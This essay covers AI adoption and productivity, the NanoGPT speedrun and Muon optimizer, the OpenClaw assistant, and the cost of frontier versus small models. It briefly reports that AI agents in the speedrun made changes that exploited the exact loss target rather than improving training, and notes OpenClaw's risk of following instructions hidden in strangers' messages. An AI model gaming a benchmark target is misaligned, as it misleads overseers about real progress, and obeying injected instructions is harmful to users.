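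Hours are an imperfect measure too. An AI agent that works alone for an hour after a one-minute instruction adds almost nothing to the hours a worker spends using AI, however much the agent gets done.

### Why productivity lagged behind use

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." By then between a quarter and just over a third of American workers used computers. Yet productivity was growing more slowly than it had for decades, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*.

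In 1990, the Stanford economist Paul David offered an explanation by comparing computers with electricity. Pethokoukis (2023) summarises his figures in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Inventors had made a practical light bulb by 1879, but around 1900 only 3 percent of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares reached half only in the 1920s.

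David blamed the delay largely on factories that still worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a steam-powered factory costs $100,000 a year to run, while a new electric one would cost $80,000 a year to run and $300,000 to build. Borrowing the $300,000 at 10 percent would add $30,000 a year in interest, so the electric factory would cost $110,000 a year and the owner keeps the old one. Once the old factory wears out, the owner has to pay for a new building anyway, and chooses an electric one because it costs less to run.

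Many factories that electrified kept the central drive shaft, so they gained little until their owners gave each machine its own motor and built lighter, single-storey buildings. Architects and engineers had to work out how to do this for many industries and sites, and it took time for enough people to gain the necessary training and experience.

Annual productivity growth in the United States rose by about one percentage point in the late 1990s. This fits David's account, but companies had also gained the web and online commerce by then, and the computers of 1987 may have been less useful than the networked ones of 1997. Faster progress in AI should shorten the lag if the earlier delay was due to inadequate technology, but better models may not help much if organisations were slow to change.

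### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton, believe that organisations are the main constraint on AI adoption. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity in importance but expect its economic and social effects to take decades.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates AI methods, applications and adoption. Researchers develop methods, such as language models, and companies turn these into applications, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Adoption includes learning to use an application and then changing jobs, organisations and laws to suit it. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan lists different obstacles at each stage, so rapid progress in methods does not by itself speed up applications or adoption.

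A method that does well in tests may not make a reliable product. The essay, in passages quoted in Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, points out that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but that this is weak evidence that it can practise law. A tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Developers often find such problems only through real use. Self-driving cars took more than two decades partly because developers had to gather experience on the road with each version.

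Organisations then have to change, which may require many people to agree. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite obvious drawbacks. They also find that AI often speeds up work that earlier software had already made efficient, while the bottleneck is a regulation or some other outside constraint.

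Narayanan and Kapoor's view does not require AI to stop improving. They say that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing new model should change anyone's confidence in it. The relevant evidence is therefore how much people use AI. They object to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months, because it mostly reflects curious people trying a new product. A year later, they say, the number of users had apparently only doubled. Nearly a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

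Their essay also relies on an estimate that generative AI assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of American work hours in August 2024. Bick and his colleagues, who made the estimate, called it "highly speculative", according to CFO Dive. Their later data put the share for that quarter at 4.1 percent, so the essay probably understated how much people were using AI. The 2026 share of 6.3 percent is well above the original range, but nearly 94 percent of work hours are still done without AI.

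A newer paper, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), measures use by occupation and task, and supports the idea that use is wide but shallow. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the paper (2026). The share reaches half in only 40 percent of occupations and less than 3 percent of tasks.

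### Would AI have to wait for organisations?

Price held back personal computers more than it holds back chatbots. Kominski and Newburger found that even in 1997, fewer than a quarter of households with incomes below $35,000 had a computer, compared with three-quarters of those with at least $75,000. Chatbots run on phones and computers that people already own, and many are free. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, cites these existing devices and the ease of typing or speaking to explain why the share of American employees using AI at work doubled to 40 percent in two years. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, argues that smartphones, search engines and social media are better comparisons than the personal computer, and that they spread in years rather than decades.

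Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access removes one delay, but they think it has made diffusion only slightly faster. The spread of computers at work gives this view some support. The share of workers using one took 13 years to double after 1984, even though workers did not have to buy the computers themselves. But their employers did, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the delay came from cost rather than the need to reorganise.

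AI might also do some of the adapting. It can write software to connect itself to a company's records, whereas an electric motor could not design a new factory. Newman suggests that AI may eventually adapt itself to existing jobs. Programming has changed fastest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90 percent of its own code. In other fields, people were still doing much of the adapting in 2025, when OpenAI sent engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models. AI also cannot easily learn procedures that staff have never written down, and it has no authority to change a law or decide who is liable for a mistake.

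Slow organisations may not be able to adapt at their own pace. Newman points out that start-ups, or companies that ignore rules as Uber ignored taxi laws, could outcompete cautious ones. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) likewise considers whether new firms might displace old ones that are slow to adopt AI. In David's account, a new factory could use electric motors from the start, but factories were expensive and old ones lasted for decades. A new software or accounting firm needs no such investment, so it could displace its competitors much sooner. A new hospital would have to satisfy the same regulators as an old one, which would protect slower hospitals for longer.

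*AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects, more basically, that even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about diffusion, slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about what AI will be able to do. It says they are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that earlier inventions gave people better tools to use with their minds, whereas AI may eventually do the thinking itself, so even a slow change could be unlike any before it.

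This is a good reason not to treat the history of electricity or computers as an upper limit on AI. It does not show that AI will spread quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this reasoning, since they already allow for rapid progress in methods. Their own argument is weakest where the developer and the user are the same company, because an AI company can use a new model to speed up its own research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to change. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

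### Productivity and jobs in 2026

According to The FRED Blog, workers reported that generative AI saved them 2.2 percent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024. Even if they had turned all of this increase in time saved into output, it would have added only about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That would be hard to detect, because productivity growth varies from year to year for many other reasons.

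Workers may also keep the time AI saves them. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of Korean workers, finds that AI saved its users 3.8 percent of their time, but they used that time to work less intensely rather than to produce more. If American workers do the same, productivity statistics will not measure this benefit to workers.

The employment figures are just as hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds signs that AI is hurting the youngest workers most in the occupations it affects. It also finds that demand for AI skills is rising across sectors. But any slowdown in hiring would hurt the youngest workers most, because more of them are looking for a first job. Their losses alone therefore cannot show how much AI has contributed.

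The share of work hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in seven quarters, which is consistent with both slow and fast change. The share will reach 50 percent in about 35 years if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or in about eight and a half years if it keeps growing by the same proportion, nearly 28 percent a year.

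## What hobbyists and small teams have contributed to AI: the Muon optimizer and the OpenClaw agent

People outside the large AI companies have improved how models learn and written programs that use them. The Muon optimizer, a training method, came out of a public contest, and Chinese companies have since used it to train much larger models. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that one programmer started over a weekend, and it relies on models that other organisations trained.

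### A race to train a small language model

In May 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, trained a small language model in 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100s, a type of data-centre chip, and published the code. The model had 124 million parameters and performed about as well as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. In June Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, cut the time to 31.4 minutes. The effort to cut training time grew into a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun.

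*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) requires every entrant to use eight H100s and reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and a loss of 3.28 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens (e^3.28 ≈ 27). Entrants may change almost anything about the model and the training method, but not the text. Since results vary from run to run, they must also submit enough runs to show that they did not reach the target by luck.

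Entrants publish their code, and the next entrant starts from it. The main reward is recognition. Jordan invites anyone who sets a record to post it and "vacuum up all the clout", and offers to help publicise it. This is collective invention, and the motive is much the same as that of Cleveland's furnace engineers.

| Date | Record (minutes) | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's original |
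| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 | Better step size and a newer way to encode word order |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | Faster software for attention, which relates each token to earlier ones |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 | Several changes by six people |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | Dozens of small improvements |

By August 2026 the record was 1.23 minutes, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient*. That is about 37 times faster than Karpathy's original. In the first eight months, nearly all the gain came from learning more from each token. The early 2025 program processed tokens at about the same rate as the original but needed 0.73 billion of them instead of 10 billion.

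Most of the ideas came from outside the contest. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, used an AI coding tool to classify the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and ideas that originated in the contest, including Muon, for 1.6. Entrants became more inventive as they ran out of published techniques to copy. Muon was the only original idea in the first 20 records, but a third of the later records introduced an original idea.

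### How Muon changes a model's parameters

An optimizer is the part of a training program that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Adam, the standard optimizer for over a decade, treats the parameters as one long list and adjusts each one separately. Muon takes into account that most of a language model's parameters belong to matrices, which are grids of numbers that act together to turn one list of numbers into another.

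An optimizer changes a matrix by adding another matrix to it, called the update. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Vᵀ picks out a set of perpendicular input directions, Σ stretches or shrinks each one by an amount called a singular value, and U turns the results into output directions. An update with two singular values, 10 and 0.1, would change the matrix a hundred times as much in one direction as in the other. Muon keeps both directions but makes both singular values roughly 1, so the update becomes approximately UVᵀ and changes the matrix about equally in each direction. One conjecture is that this helps because the weak directions often carry patterns that are rare in the text but still worth learning.

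Calculating U, Σ and V exactly would take too long, because the optimizer has to do this for every matrix at every step. Muon instead scales the update so that no singular value exceeds 1, then applies a formula five times. Each time, the formula turns every singular value x into 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. The program can do this by multiplying matrices, which graphics chips do very quickly, without ever working out the singular values. In the example, scaling turns 10 and 0.1 into about 1 and 0.01, and the formula then brings them together:

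| Times applied | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The formula multiplies very small values by more than three each time, so they quickly catch up with the larger ones. The values end up between about 0.7 and 1.1, not exactly 1, but Jordan found that this hardly matters. With Muon, the model needed about a third less text to reach the same loss, and the calculation added less than 2 percent to the time each run took.

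Muon had several sources. The idea of using this type of formula came from a draft paper by the researchers Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, and the underlying mathematics dates from 1933. Jordan worked out many of the details in an earlier race to train image-recognition models, which Jordan described in an April 2024 blog post. Later, mathematicians at the Flatiron Institute and New York University calculated the best coefficients for each application of the formula. Their version, Polar Express, helped set new speedrun records.

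Jordan announced Muon in a blog post instead of an academic paper. Many papers had claimed to beat Adam, often by comparing a well-tuned new method with a badly tuned Adam. Developers had ignored nearly all of them. In the speedrun, anyone who could make Adam work as well as Muon could take the record by switching back to it. Contestants therefore had a reason to look for flaws in Muon, a reason that the inventor of a new method usually lacks.

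### Muon in much larger models

Developers have since used Muon in commercial models, although its success with 124 million parameters did not guarantee that it would work in them. Varun Srivastava, who set several speedrun records and publishes as varunneal, reports that the developers of two Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on another Chinese model, says that the developers used Muon for most of the model because it sped up learning and made training more stable. They kept a version of Adam for a few parts, including those that handle the model's input and output.

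Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K2, had to modify Muon first. Its researchers found that the original version learned faster at the start but let some parameters grow too large in long training runs. They solved this by adding weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Ordinary weight decay had done more harm than good in the speedrun, probably because such short runs ended before the parameters could grow too large. The speedrun produced a method worth trying, but only a company that could afford long runs was likely to find this problem.

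Researchers disagree about how much training compute Muon saves. Lingle's *AdamW or Muon?* cites a 2025 paper in which Moonshot's researchers found that Muon roughly doubled what a given amount of compute could achieve. fzliu's *Systematic Evaluation of Deep Learning Optimizers Reveals Limited Speedup Over AdamW* summarises a paper that found much smaller gains after tuning ten optimizers equally carefully. Muon's advantage over Adam shrank as models grew, and at 1.2 billion parameters training was only 1.1 times faster. If that trend continued, Muon would offer almost no extra speed in a model as large as Kimi K2. But companies that pay for very large training runs have kept choosing Muon, so some of its benefit, perhaps its greater stability, probably remains at that scale.

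Muon shows that people outside the big companies can still improve a basic part of how large models learn. They could do so because Muon's advantage was already visible in a model that takes minutes to train. But some improvements help only at much larger scales. METR cites a 2025 analysis that found the biggest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Contestants who test everything on a tiny model would probably miss or reject many of these. They may also adopt tricks that help only tiny models, as Jordan acknowledges.

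### Who set the records

The race is cheap to enter. In January 2026, Karpathy reported that about three hours on a machine with eight H100s cost around $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). At that rate, a run timed at 1.23 minutes costs about 50 cents, although preparing the program can add several untimed minutes. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the speedrun of early 2025 needed about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need more than ten million times as many.

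In July, METR (2026) published interviews with two of the most prolific contestants. Each had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. One started with a free chip from Google and later rented one, while the other received more than half of the money from Prime Intellect, an AI company. Both worked mainly on one chip at a time and used all eight only for final tests. One of them said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

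They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One contestant spent about three days over Christmas testing some 30 ideas, and the one that worked made training 3.1 percent faster. The two spent 5 to 40 hours on each of six records. METR roughly estimates that all the contestants together spent about 1,650 hours on successful entries and the experiments behind them, less than one person's full-time work for a year. The estimate is based partly on an AI model's judgement of the code and leaves out the work behind the published research that contestants borrowed.

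The contestants could learn from failures quickly, as the Wrights did with their gliders. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes an entry that three Yale students submitted in May 2026 for a class, using chips their instructors provided. They tried a couple of dozen ideas, some suggested by AI models, and most made the results worse. The idea that worked took about 15 lines of code. It let each part of the attention mechanism remove some redundant information, with 36 new parameters controlling how much. This cut the training steps needed to reach the target from 1,440 to 1,410, saving about 0.6 seconds. The students concluded that it was easier to add something new than to replace a part that other contestants had been tuning for months.

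Some contestants were amateurs. One of the most successful had a job outside AI and had studied language models for about six months in their spare time. Others were professional researchers, and several AI companies entered. As in early aviation, many participants were highly trained. By METR's count, ten of the 38 contributors produced 90 percent of the speedup.

Jordan now works at OpenAI, which fits Hans Ellenberger's prediction that successful amateurs would soon work for manufacturers. But the contest stayed open, unlike the Wrights' work, and Jordan was still checking entries in May 2026.

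### AI agents enter the race

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little or no supervision, began to appear in the list of records in late 2025. By April 2026, four records were credited jointly to an agent and a person. METR considers all four fairly shallow, though no more so than many recent human records. One agent found that the program had not been applying one of its settings, an error people had missed for months. The agents' developers did not report how much guidance they gave or how many attempts failed, so it is hard to tell how much the agents did alone. In June the company Recursive used an automated system to cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*.

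METR then tested six models without human help. It started them from the record of March 2026 and gave each up to $10,000 for computing and the model's own running costs. The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. METR estimates that humans spend roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement, so a person with $10,000 might have achieved 4 percent. The agents compared better with humans on small budgets. Opus 4.8 matched the estimated human rate up to about $3,300, but it improved little with further spending.

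These comparisons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human labour. If a 1 percent improvement takes $10,000 of human labour, Opus 4.8 kept up with people until it had spent $14,400. METR's setup also wasted money, because the agents had constant use of 32 chips. The quality of the agents' work is easier to judge. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of their ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some other changes exploited the exact loss target instead of improving training.

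Prime Intellect ran larger experiments on another version of the contest, in which entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and whoever needs the fewest training steps wins. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents did about 10,000 runs over two weeks. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, while the human record was 2,990. The runs used about 14,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $42,000 at the $3 an hour that Karpathy's figures imply. That is more than ten times what either of METR's interviewees spent. The agents relied on methods that human contestants had recently published, and when Prime Intellect required them to come up with new ideas, they did not beat the baseline. Its staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents but sometimes to correct or restart them.

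A few months later, newer models did much better with less help. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the agents had no internet access and started from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The human record had by then fallen to 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap, while GPT-5.5 closed only 8 percent. The models mostly found the same ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The best ones ran more careful experiments, retested ideas that had failed earlier and removed changes that no longer helped.

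That may be less of a handicap than it seems, since borrowed and adapted ideas also produced most of the human speedup. Agents that can search the literature and test variations continuously can already do much of what contestants did. Fable 5's best run used eight chips for almost nine days, which would cost about $5,000 at $3 per chip-hour, not counting the model. A dedicated hobbyist could afford one such run, but Prime Intellect usually started at least three per model and continued the most promising one, and a company can afford hundreds. If agents take over most of the testing, a contestant's budget may matter more than it did when progress was limited by ideas.

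### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025 and did not have to train a model to create it. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on the user's own device and works through messaging apps they already use. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* calls it the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, a website where programmers share code. By 26 August 2026, it had about 388,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. People had also made 81,000 copies of the code to work on, and the project had recorded more than 80,000 changes.

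Stars are a poor measure of use, because people can give one with a single click, without installing the software. The number of changes is better evidence that people were working on the project, but AI agents can now write changes with very little human effort. Some contributors ran automated systems that searched OpenClaw for problems and submitted hundreds of proposed changes each. Steinberger calls these submissions "prompt requests", a play on "pull requests", the usual term for proposed changes.

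Agents also let people who could not program contribute. One maintainer says that a good proportion of the accepted changes from first-time contributors came from people who were not developers but had a problem to solve. They described what they needed to an agent, and the maintainers helped them finish the code.

As writing code became easier, reviewing it became the bottleneck. Maintainers began to ask contributors for screenshots, tests and records of their conversations with agents, and used AI to help with reviews. They also found they could not rely on a contributor's reputation. They treated a history of accepted work as a sign of trustworthiness, so some people copied other contributors' proposals to build one up. Someone who gained their trust this way might later have found it easier to slip harmful code into a program that runs on many people's computers.

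An assistant that can act for its user is risky even when none of its code is malicious. The more files and accounts it can reach, the more useful it is, and the more damage it can do if it makes a mistake or follows instructions hidden in a stranger's message. Users complained when OpenClaw's maintainers restricted the assistant's access, but looser settings risked security incidents. Steinberger says it is hard to make the assistant both convenient and safe enough by default. The maintainers also cut back on outside software after attacks elsewhere showed that a program can be compromised through the components it relies on. They received security training through a GitHub fund whose backers include Microsoft, Shopify and Stripe.

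OpenClaw depends on language models much as the Altair depended on Intel's chip. A company that supplies a model can raise its price, restrict its use or launch a competing product, as chipmakers did when they sold calculators in competition with MITS. OpenAI and Meta, which both train their own models, have since launched personal agents called Dots and Muse. Open-weight models offer developers some protection, because a company cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

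OpenClaw is good evidence that one programmer can start a popular AI product without a large company's resources, but much weaker evidence that amateurs can advance AI itself, because the assistant's abilities come mainly from the underlying models. Steinberger was also an experienced programmer who had contributed to open-source software for many years. He later joined OpenAI, as Jordan had. OpenClaw continued as an open project, and by the time of GitHub's interviews its maintainers included an engineer at the software company Red Hat and two people who worked for a new OpenClaw Foundation.

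## Whether AI will move from data centres to personal machines

Computers spread from large organisations into homes within about twenty years, and Ahn expects AI to follow a similar path. On this view, today's AI resembles the mainframe, a large central computer that people used through terminals with no computing power of their own. Most people who use AI now similarly type questions into a phone or laptop, and a data centre computes the answers.

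Ahn sees early signs that AI is moving to personal machines. Many new devices contain chips for running AI models, small models are becoming more capable, and software can search a user's files and pass the relevant parts to a model. A model on the user's device could respond faster, work without a connection and keep private data on the device. Ahn also hopes for a greater variety of models. If every investment firm relied on the same central model, one flaw could cause them all to make the same mistake at once, whereas firms with their own models would make different mistakes.

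Ahn expects companies to keep training and updating the core models in data centres, while people adapt them and run them on their own machines. This weakens the argument about variety, since personal models based on the same core model could share its flaws. The comparison with the personal computer also suggests a larger role for hobbyists and small firms than Ahn forecasts, because they designed and sold early personal computers as well as using them.

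### Using, running, adapting and training

Using a model is cheap. Many chatbots are free, and programmers pay by the token. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI charges $2 per million tokens sent to Kimi K3.1 Pro, its best open-weight model, and $10 per million tokens the model produces, so a 1,000-token answer costs one cent. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, costs twice as much. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so a task that costs $10 today might cost less than 80 cents in a year.

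Running a model on one's own hardware requires downloadable weights and enough memory to hold them. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that models running on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. A copy of the analysis on Longterm Wiki gives a lag of 6 to 12 months for models of up to 40 billion parameters on a gaming card that cost less than $2,500. According to that copy, the real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

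Kimi K3.1 Pro is 70 times larger than that. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed, according to the Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). The model uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, but the machine has to keep the rest available because the next token may need different ones. *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* (Martindale, 2026) had made the same point about its predecessor, which was cheap to use but needed powerful hardware.

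Three machines with eight H100s each would have enough memory for the compressed version. Renting them would cost about $73 an hour at the rate Karpathy reported for the speedrun. The same money would buy 7.3 million tokens of output from Moonshot, far more than one person could read in an hour. A company with thousands of customers can keep such machines busy, but an individual would leave them mostly idle. Sharing a central machine is therefore still economical for the largest models, as it was for mainframes.

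The memory needed to adapt a model depends on how much of it the user changes. The least demanding method trains a small set of additional parameters, called an adapter, and leaves the original ones unchanged. This takes only somewhat more memory than running the model, so one gaming card can probably adapt a compressed model of up to about 40 billion parameters. Retraining every parameter takes much more, because the computer also has to store the optimizer's records. A common allowance is 16 bytes per parameter, which comes to 45 terabytes for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Holding that much takes about 560 H100s, which together rent for roughly $1,700 an hour. Some companies now design models to be adapted. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that the first model from Thinking Machines, an American start-up, has open weights and is meant for extensive customising.

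Training a speedrun model from scratch costs about 50 cents. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that training a frontier model cost hundreds of millions of dollars as of July 2026. The largest estimate of training compute for any model, according to Our World in Data, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, nearly two billion times as many as the speedrun needed in early 2025.

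### The "Meek Models" argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, researchers at MIT, argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that a small training budget will become less of a disadvantage over time. They compare a frontier developer, which spends more every year, with a "meek" developer, whose small budget stays the same. Better chips and training methods help both. The frontier developer can also buy more chips, but each further increase in compute improves its model less than the last.

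They use a formula that earlier researchers fitted to language models:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the model's loss and C is its training compute in operations. The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Halving the rest of the loss takes nearly 90 times as much compute.

Suppose both developers start with $1,000, which buys 10²⁰ operations at the price the paper assumes. The first term of the formula is then about 0.85, so both models have a loss of 2.55. Each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations and better methods make each operation 2.8 times as useful, so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.92-fold. The frontier developer also increases its spending 3.57-fold each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold.

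| Years | Frontier budget | Meek budget | Frontier loss | Meek loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | $1,000 | 1.95 | 2.15 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | $1,000 | 1.81 | 1.99 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | $1,000 | 1.71 | 1.80 | 0.09 |

The gap in loss between the frontier developer and the meek one is widest after about 3.3 years (ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57)). Murray puts the peak at roughly five years in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, an article from MIT's business school, and the paper itself gives about ten under an older version of the formula. In every version the gap eventually shrinks. After ten years the frontier developer spends 336,000 times as much as the meek one, but its loss is only 0.09 lower.

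The same figures are less encouraging when measured in time. The meek developer needs almost ten years to reach the loss that the frontier developer reached in five, and more than nineteen to reach the loss it reached in ten. Its lag therefore grows from almost five years to more than nine, even as the difference in loss disappears. Whether this lag matters depends on how much people value the last small improvements.

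Gundlach and colleagues expect that access to strong AI could become as common as owning a computer. Their evidence is better for models that are cheap to use than for models that are cheap to train. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, the best model priced at 50 cents to $1 per million tokens rapidly gained on the best model overall. They had no good data on training compute, so they compared models by number of parameters instead, and the gap between smaller models and the leader seemed to be constant or growing. Their argument covers only models that learn to predict human text. They are unsure whether it applies to models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data, and developers now rely heavily on both.

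### When a small difference in scores matters

The same research group later qualified its conclusion. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap eventually disappears on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without an upper limit, the gap disappears only if scores grow extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The length of task that a model can complete has no obvious limit and has grown much faster than that.

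The two kinds of measure can describe the same pair of models. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and one mistake ruins it. In this invented example, both models halve their error rates between the first year and a later one:

| Model | Chance of a mistake per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, first year | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
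| Meek, first year | 0.2% | 98.0% | 346 steps |
| Frontier, later | 0.05% | 99.5% | 1,386 steps |
| Meek, later | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |

The gap on the ten-step task shrinks from one percentage point to half a point, but the gap in task length doubles from 347 steps to 693. A user who checks the work every ten steps would hardly notice the difference, while one who wants to hand over a month-long project would pay a lot for the better model. The exact numbers would differ for real agents, because they can correct some of their mistakes.

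For some purposes a model only has to be good enough. Fogelson and colleagues point out that chess programs keep improving with more computing power, but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. Personal computers were also less powerful than the largest computers of their time, but they became popular because they were powerful enough to run a spreadsheet. In a competition, however, a tiny advantage can decide who wins. If a contract always goes to the company with the best model, a company whose model is almost as good earns nothing.

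The argument also assumes that better methods reach everyone. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, faster than the 2.8-fold fall in the original paper. If every developer had these better methods, meek models would catch up sooner. But Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that a company can keep its best methods and data secret, which would slow everyone else down. Muon spread because its inventor published it, which a company might not have done.

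### What the leading companies spend

Frontier AI is also quickly getting more expensive. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold a year. Chips deliver about 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, so most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending. That spending is rising far faster than airliner development costs did.

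Poleg's chart, which uses Epoch's database, shows a slower rise. The most expensive training run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, whereas growth of 3.5 times a year would have made it about 65 times as expensive. Missing data may explain part of the difference, because about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading models, have no estimate of training compute. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) forecast in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that the largest models would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which is plausible at either rate of growth.

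A developer also pays for research, failed experiments and the computers that run its models for customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Companies have committed to building more computing capacity. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and one that Meta is building should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

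These sums show that leading companies expect the next improvement to be worth paying for. Their spending is consistent with the "Meek Models" argument, which assumes that frontier spending keeps growing. The companies could be wrong, and if their revenue stopped growing, they would have to cut spending, which would help smaller developers catch up.

### How far open-weight models trailed in December 2026

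*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight models were 71 to 130 days behind when they were released.

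The gap depends partly on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day each day since, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. An average avoids this problem, and Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models trail by four to six months on tests whose questions are public but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Researchers also disagree about the trend. The same analysis finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, whereas *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it was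 widest, at nearly ten months, in December 2024 and has since shrunk. For hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a lag of six to seven months.

Models with similar scores can also perform differently in practical work. At its launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro came second on one combined index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. But 问舟 reports that it came first among open-weight models and only thirteenth overall on a ranking based on more than 17,500 real sessions in which people gave it long tasks. Its rank does not show how much worse it was than the twelve models above it, but people choosing an agent for long tasks would have had better options.

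Evidence on task length is more favourable to open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed models, and that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long at any given time. In its data, task length has doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates continued, open models would catch up, even though task length has no upper limit.

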